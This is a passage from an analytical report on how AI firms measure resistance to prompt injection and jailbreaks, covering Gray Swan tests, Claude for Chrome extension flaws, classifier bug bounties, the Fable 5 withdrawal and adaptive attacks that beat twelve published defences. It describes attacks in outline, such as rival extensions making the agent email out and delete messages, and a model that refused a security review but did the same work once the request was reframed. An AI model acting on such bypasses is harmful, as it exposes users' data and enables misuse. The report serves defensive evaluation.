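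Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life because Shade is trained on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets far more attempts than a real attacker could make unnoticed. Both points are reasonable, but Gray Swan trained the first version of Shade against older Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones, which made that test too easy in one respect. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might have done better.

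Even within a single test, the result depends heavily on what is counted. Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, but it broke in at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%. Anthropic publishes both figures. A less careful company could use the first to advertise, accurately, that its agent "blocks 98% of attacks", and a critic could use the second to say, just as accurately, that the agent failed in nearly half of its tests.

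The Shade results also showed a side effect of Fable 5.1's classifiers, which are meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks. When a classifier fires, the product passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests in the harder Shade test went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through that model, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse by users had therefore weakened the product's defence against outsiders, or at least had prevented the stronger model from providing it. The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus 4.8, since the classifiers sent it the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

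### The arithmetic of trying again

The success rate for one attempt doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% success rate per attempt, that chance is about 63% over 100 attempts and about 95% over 300.

An attack can fail every time in testing and still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate were 3%, 100 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. A tester who sees 100 failures can therefore rule out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

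For Fable 5.1 in auto mode, 1,100 failed attempts would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.27%. But that treats the ten attempts in each environment as independent, although a page that fails to fool the agent once will probably fail again. If each of the 110 environments counts only once, the limit rises to about 2.7%. A fair figure lies somewhere between the two, and it applies only to attacks like the ones Anthropic used, not to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

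Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far real attempts are from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the chance that a strong attack gets through within a certain number of attempts:

| Attempts | Gray Swan's result | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

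The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but very inaccurate for a hundred, because some scenarios are easy to attack and fail early, while others resist however often the attacker tries. The browser results for Fable 5.1 show the same clustering. The 29 successes without safeguards occurred in only ten of the 110 environments, whereas 29 successes spread at random would have occurred in about 26.

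Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded more often when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 did far better on the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, with rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. Those figures are averages based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. For agents that work through the screen, the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%.

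Clustering helps the defender, so the formula can overstate the risk from an attacker who repeats one trick. But an attacker who studies each failure and adjusts the next attempt has a rising chance of success, which the formula can underestimate.

For mass attacks, the expected number of victims matters more, and calculating it doesn't require the attempts to be independent. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email, containing a hidden instruction, to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it. If each agent has a 1% chance of following the instruction, the attacker gets ten victims on average. Dependence changes only how the victims are spread across such emails. Because the agents all use the same model, most emails may fool none of them, while an occasional one fools hundreds.

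### What OpenAI, Google and the NCSC say

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. That December, according to The Decoder, the company admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI compared the problem to scams aimed at people, which never go away entirely, and described an automated attacker it had trained to find weaknesses in Atlas before criminals did. In the terms used earlier, this is a process claim, because customers learn that OpenAI is looking for flaws but not how often attacks work. OpenAI does publish some prompt injection benchmarks, which VentureBeat found in the GPT-5.2 system card, but VentureBeat found no breakdown by agent type like the one Anthropic gives.

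Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's newer personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. If an injection succeeds against such an agent, the user could lose money as well as data.

Google's December 2025 post *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to agentic browsers. Google relies partly on classifiers but puts more emphasis on limiting what the agent can do. A second model, which does not see the raw web pages, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. Rules restrict which sites the agent may read from or act on during a task, and Chrome asks the user before steps such as a payment. The site rules are structural, so an engineer could look for a case in which the agent breaks them, but the second model's check depends on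 its judgement, which can be wrong.

These positions agree with David C's view, set out for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there may never be a complete fix. Anthropic's measured rates of zero don't contradict it. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still produce no successful attacks about 27% of the time. David C's argument is also about attacks in general, including those that no test set contains yet.

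The September benchmark suggests that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan ran the tests, which is better than a company testing its own models, but Anthropic chose which results to publish and doesn't know which safeguards the other companies had switched on. Anthropic also left out models that recent competitions had targeted, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models in front of them, which makes those models look worse. This correction is sensible, but it means that the benchmark reports on models its attackers had never practised on, whereas attackers will practise constantly on a popular product.

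### A flaw that no injection rate would show

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security published a flaw in Claude for Chrome. The extension has nine built-in tasks that a user can start with a click. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the extension did not check whether a click came from a person, so another extension in the same browser could fake one and Claude would start the task as if the user had asked for it. The flaw had nothing to do with how well the model resists hidden instructions. The tasks could involve the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, and OffSeq, a threat-monitoring service, also lists Salesforce, where companies keep customer records.

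An attacker could exploit the flaw only if the victim already had a malicious extension installed, and could then choose only among the nine tasks. By default, OODA Loop reports, Claude also asked the user to confirm before doing anything sensitive. Manifold rated the flaw high with that setting and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data without asking them. A second finding concerned how the extension decides whether to ask for permission, and attackers could not exploit it on its own.

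The attacker triggered instructions that Anthropic had written, so Claude had no hostile text to resist. Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, according to The Hacker News (2026), but the label fits poorly because in a prompt injection the attacker writes the instructions. The attack worked equally well whether the user had chosen an Opus, Sonnet or Fable model, as one would expect of a fault in the extension's ordinary code. The flaw would have been just as serious if the true rate of successful prompt injections had been zero.

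The flaw also remained after an earlier repair. Researchers at LayerX, another security company, had shown that other extensions could give Claude for Chrome their own instructions. In one demonstration, described by CPO Magazine, they had it summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside account and delete the sent message. Anthropic responded by restricting outsiders to the fixed list of tasks. LayerX called this a partial fix that left the root cause in place, and Manifold's finding supports that judgement. Choosing from nine tasks gives an attacker much less power than writing new ones, but the repair did not check who was sending the request.

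Anthropic's response to Manifold was slow. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that Manifold sent both findings through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The faulty code was still unchanged eight updates later, in version 1.0.80 of the extension (7 July 2026). According to OffSeq, Anthropic acknowledged the report and said it was tracking the problem as part of a broader issue. The flaw gave other extensions a way to use access that the user had granted only to Claude, so the missing check is not excused by the fact that a malicious extension often puts the user in trouble anyway.

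A browser agent's injection rate covers only attacks delivered through content the model reads. A buyer who compares agents by that rate would miss flaws in the rest of the software, including its buttons, settings and permissions. Those parts need conventional security work, such as code review and quick fixes for reported bugs.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

Simon Willison wrote of the May 2025 figures that letting one attack in ten through was "still really bad", and that "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." The standard comes from problems such as SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent every time a programmer uses them. Nobody would accept a database library that let through one malicious command in a hundred, because attackers would look for that command and use it everywhere.

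Two days before Claude for Chrome launched, Willison predicted that the whole idea of a browser extension with an agent inside was "fatally flawed", and the launch did not change Willison's mind. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) still gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can report a rate honestly even when the rate is too high.

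Publishing an imperfect rate has advantages over using a phrase like "multi-layered safeguards". VentureBeat argues that it gives companies something to base purchasing decisions on. It also lets others correct the developer, which they could not do with a vague assurance. While preparing the September system card, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in earlier ones. Some results labelled as coming from models without extended reasoning had come from models that were using it. If Anthropic had published only the favourable browser result, customers would also not have learned that a misuse classifier was sending their requests to a more vulnerable model.

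A precise number can lead people to trust a test more than they should. Anthropic's browser evaluation is internal, so a customer can't easily repeat it. A developer that wants a good figure can choose a weak attacker, count attempts instead of scenarios, or allow only one try, without making the figure false. A rate is useful to a buyer only if it comes with the number of attempts, a description of the attacker and a list of the safeguards that were on. Anthropic's system cards include these details, which a headline of "0%" leaves out.

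Whether 99% protection is good enough depends on how much harm a successful attack can do. For an agent that can delete a mailbox or make payments, Willison's standard is the right one, and a filter that sometimes fails can't meet it. Such an agent needs limits that hold even when the model is fooled, such as a confirmation step or a design like CaMeL's.

Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude for Chrome compared prompt injection to phishing emails, but a successful injection is probably easier to reuse. Everyone on the same version relies on the same model and filters, so a page that works against one copy will probably work against most of them. Employees differ, and a trick that works on one often fails on the next. Companies do keep employing staff who would fall for one phishing email in a hundred, but this difference weakens the argument, which defenders of browser agents sometimes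 make, that people get fooled too.

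## Anthropic's classifiers and Claude Fable 5: the claim that no universal jailbreak was found

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection, but for jailbreaks it has usually reported how many hours people spent attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of blocked requests. It first made this claim in February 2025 about a research prototype, and repeated it in June 2026 about Claude Fable 5. Three days later, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow.

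### The 2025 bounty

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's output. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of the content the system should allow or refuse. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, Anthropic generated many example prompts and answers for each category, translated some into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trained the classifiers on these examples, along with harmless questions to keep them from blocking too much. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can amend the list and retrain the classifiers.

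Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions and took too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version. It tested that version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers. The attacks succeeded against Claude 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The lighter version raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000, a difference too small to be statistically significant. It also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

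The two main results therefore come from different systems. Skilled people attacked the prototype, which was too restrictive to sell, while the version that Anthropic could afford to run had been tested only against a fixed set of machine-written attacks.

### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The 339 participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, putting in about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. No one got detailed answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

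Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and change the method considerably for some questions. The other two jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total and published their names.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

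Even so, if finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, as the demo suggests, a 3,000-hour bounty will find none about 44% of the time. This calculation is rough because the demo and the bounty differed in their questions and conditions, but the bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak is quite compatible with a system that a determined group could break in a week.

### The next generation

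The first classifiers judged questions and answers separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that reads both together. In tests with human attackers, this cut the number of successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it required 50% more computation.

Anthropic reduced the compute needed by checking exchanges in two stages. A lightweight probe screens every exchange, using the numbers the model computes internally while answering. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a larger classifier. The system adds about 1% to compute, and during a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

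Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expresses this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, but the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. Testers averaged one attempt about every 31 seconds, which suggests that many attempts were small variations on earlier ones or came from scripts.

Anthropic also found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive poor advice. The loss varied a lot between methods, though, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

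In the same post, Anthropic writes that its earlier bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, although in 2025 it reported that the jailbreak was found in the public demo. The discrepancy is small, but it makes the two systems' records harder to compare. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, later broke through classifiers that companies had deployed.

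### What the hours are worth

Anthropic could have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak even if one had drawn detailed answers to nine of the ten questions, because the bounty's rules would have counted that jailbreak as a failure. It could still be enough for someone who needs the answer to only one of those questions.

The high bar makes sense for weapons because building one takes many steps. An attacker needs a method that works repeatedly, and a trick that works on one question may not help much. The reasoning is weaker for hacking, where a single working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can be enough to break into a system.

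The definition of a universal jailbreak has also changed. In 2025, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer every question on a list, which an outside judge could check by counting answers. By the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any method that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". This definition is harder to apply, because people could disagree about whether a jailbreak that removed most of the safeguards qualified.

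The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the classic case against this kind of evidence in a 1998 essay on contests in which companies offered prizes for breaking their encryption. He argued that the analysis in a contest is uncontrolled. Ten people who work for 100 hours each may all try the same dozen attacks, and they may not be skilled. Prizes are also small compared with what experts can earn elsewhere. If nobody wins, the product may be strong, or the people who could have broken it may have spent their time on other work.

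Much of this applies to Anthropic's bounty. A $15,000 prize spread over 3,000 hours comes to $5 an hour, and Anthropic would have paid it only for a successful jailbreak. A criminal group or a government might value the same jailbreak far more and assign a full-time team to finding it.

Still, paid testing gives at least a rough lower limit on the effort an attack takes. If 183 people with a financial incentive cannot find a universal jailbreak in two months, a casual user is unlikely to stumble on one. This helps against many kinds of misuse, because most would-be attackers have little money or patience.

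The argument is stronger when the same testers also attack other products. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Because the testers had shown that they could break some models, their failure to break the other two is more convincing evidence of security. Anthropic's bounty did not include such a comparison.

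Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a third measure, the chance that a single attempt gets through. In November 2026, its test of safeguards against chemical misuse put that chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can compare products using dollars or percentages from a shared test, but not using hours from separate bounties.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

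In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic considered a general release too dangerous. On 9 June, Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shared one underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations, while Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to everyone.

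Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". When its classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The evidence took the same form as in 2025. An external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Other outside teams had also failed to find one for long agentic tasks "so far", but UK AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic added that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that they could be caught.

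The remark about UK AISI is probably the most informative part. A thousand hours without a success is weak evidence by itself, because a system as breakable as the one in the 2025 demo would last that long about three times in four. A skilled team's quick progress is a more specific warning, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it.

Later accounts soon dropped the qualification "so far". ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that outside teams "also failed to find universal jailbreaks". Three days after the launch, Anthropic wrote in a public statement defending the safeguards that no testers had found a universal jailbreak, and it did not mention UK AISI's progress.

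The launch post also reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests, even when the partner combined them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That is a good and necessary result on a static test, but the jailbreak that caused the withdrawal took several steps and was not a well-known technique.

### The withdrawal

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke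 that day.

At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the threat.

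The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

Talks followed, and on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

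### Was it a bypass?

People who knew the details disagreed about whether Amazon had broken anything. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and specializes in handling vulnerability reports, read Amazon's report because Anthropic had shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes, in several further steps done partly by hand.

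Moussouris concluded, "That is not a guardrail bypass." Defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the fix, and Moussouris argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Willison (2026) agreed, pointing out that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Most of them relied on other people's accounts of Amazon's report, since Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

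The administration considered the finding a serious failure. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described it as a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

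The government may have had other motives. Herrera and Nolan describe earlier disputes over military use of Anthropic's models and over which foreign companies could have access to Mythos. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order reflected objective security concerns.

Anthropic's own description changed over the month. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, referred to a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. Company officials told the administration that it did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called it "a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards" and reported that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

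Anthropic reconciles these positions with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets a request within this margin past the classifiers but doesn't unlock dangerous behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor.

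It still seems fair to call this a bypass, because Fable 5 refused a task and then did much of the same work when the researchers described it differently. The safeguard therefore failed to do what Anthropic intended. The exploit code also makes the "minor" label questionable, because in a detailed list of cyber uses published after the relaunch, Anthropic classifies exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block.

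But Anthropic has good evidence that the actual harm was slight. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

That comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Because those flaws were already known or had been planted, it does not establish whether the same approach would have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models miss, which was the danger that justified the safeguards. Testing that would require difficult, unpublished vulnerabilities.

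The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak remained true throughout by Anthropic's definition, but the government wanted to know whether people could get at Mythos's hacking abilities. A thousand hours of failed attempts to remove every safeguard at once did not show whether someone could get round one of them.

### "Blocked in over 99% of cases"

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model might give information that "isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker".

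This is a rate claim that covers only one technique, which Anthropic already had when it trained the classifier. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. Outsiders could not repeat the test without Amazon's report. A small change might also make the technique a different one, to which the figure would not apply.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it reflects well on Fable 5 but makes the original order harder to explain, because the department issued that order while the old safeguards were in place.

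Anthropic acknowledged that the repair, a new classifier, would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The size of the increase matters because attacks are rare compared with ordinary work. Suppose that one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it flagged would be harmless. These figures are invented, but any filter that looks for something rare has this problem.

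In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the classifier's false alarms burden defenders rather than attackers. Defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they get a weaker model when a request trips the classifier, while attackers can turn to foreign or openly available models. Moussouris also expects other American companies to adopt oversensitive guardrails so that the government does not single them out. Anthropic says it accepted the false alarms to make the model's other abilities widely available, and that it will reduce false alarms over time.

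The repair is also odd because the product passes requests that the classifier blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse, the user may get much the same answer. The block makes more sense as protection against harder requests that only Fable 5 could fulfil, but the 99% figure does not measure those. The same handover later let prompt injections through in the tests of Fable 5.1.

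### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued about how serious the jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks when users get round a model's restrictions.

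The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
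| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

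Assessors can raise the level the formula produces if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or because no fix is likely soon. This rule prevents a company from lowering an embarrassing score afterwards, but the company can still choose low scores on the four axes initially. The draft also leaves open who decides when a developer and a government disagree.

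Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that led to the same finding today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

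Measuring against existing tools is sensible, since blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero for capability gain, making it CJS-0 unless an assessor chose to raise it. Anthropic drafted the scale, and the result would have supported its side of an argument about its own product. That is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

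Because the baseline rises as AI models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower each year, even though attackers as a whole are becoming more capable. A company with weak safeguards can also lower the scores of jailbreaks against its competitors' models by making dangerous abilities widely available. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but a government may care just as much about the total danger.

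Discoverability can move a score in the other direction. A jailbreak scores zero on that axis while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and scores the maximum once it is public. A CJS level therefore needs a date, as a test result does.

The scale is also useful only if people report jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that the channel does not pay for reports, and that Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is far less open. If Anthropic later says that nobody has reported a universal cyber jailbreak through the unpaid channel, that will be weaker evidence than the 2025 bounty provided, because the people best able to find one will have had less reason to look for it or report it.

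By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had taken up the idea. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum has proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the severity score for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by the capabilities they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match three of the four CJS axes. A shared scale would make it harder for each developer to define severity in its own favour, but it may not produce consistent scores, since Microsoft and the US government rated EchoLeak differently under CVSS.

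## Twelve published defences that reported near-zero attack rates

Outsiders can usually test a product such as Copilot only as its users or attackers would. Many other defences are easier to check because researchers and companies have published them as papers or free software, often with an attack success rate close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They got past all twelve, and against most of them more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the fourteen researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the study appeared at USENIX Security, a leading conference, in 2026.

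### The defences and the results

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. RPO adds an automatically tuned passage that discourages harmful answers.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign instead retrain the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other two are meant to stop prompt injection.

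Four defences are separate classifiers: PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard, a detector from the security company Protect AI, and Model Armor, a proprietary Google product.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while reading the outside text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions, the outside text probably caused them.

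For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, then adjusted it according to how the system responded. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, transcribed the rates from the study's main chart:

| Defence | Method | Static or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Added text | 21% | 95% |
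| RPO | Added text | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retraining | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Retraining | 62% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Retraining | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 0% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

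The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table is not a ranking. For Data Sentinel, the 80% is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as that of a model with no defence.

Five defences start at 15% or more, which is hardly near zero. The reason is that many figures in the "static or weak" column are not the developers' own. The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents, and for seven of these the chart's first figure matches their own rerun of an old, fixed attack. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%, and the rerun gave 5%. Microsoft had put Spotlighting's rate "below the threshold of detection" in its own test. The rerun gave 28% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely better than the 30% with no defence at all. (Model Armor is the exception. The chart has 0%, but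 the study's detailed results give 28% with the same model.)

The study also included a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant beat each of the 40 challenges, which combined different models, defences and tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON, compared with 11.1% without it. On five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it.

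Of the 29 scenarios that both the human participants and the automated attack tried, the participants together succeeded in 100%, the best individual participant in 75%, and the automated attack in 69%.

### Why the first tests misled

Nasr and colleagues blame the way developers tested their defences. Many used fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models. A defence trained on similar attacks can score well by recognising them, so a good score is weak evidence that it would handle new ones. Other developers used automated attacks, but ran them with too little computing power or took them from earlier work without adapting them to the defence.

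Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can be badly misleading. When GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, was tested with no added defence, the old AgentDojo attack never succeeded, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could have added any filter, measured a 0% success rate for the old attack, and wrongly credited the filter.

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, isolated the effect of adaptation by keeping the scenarios, attackers, defending models and scoring the same. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, rising to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could respond to earlier failures over 15 rounds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences for a small open model. The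 average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a much smaller gap than most of those in the table.

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had defeated eight defences for agents in this way, with attack success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

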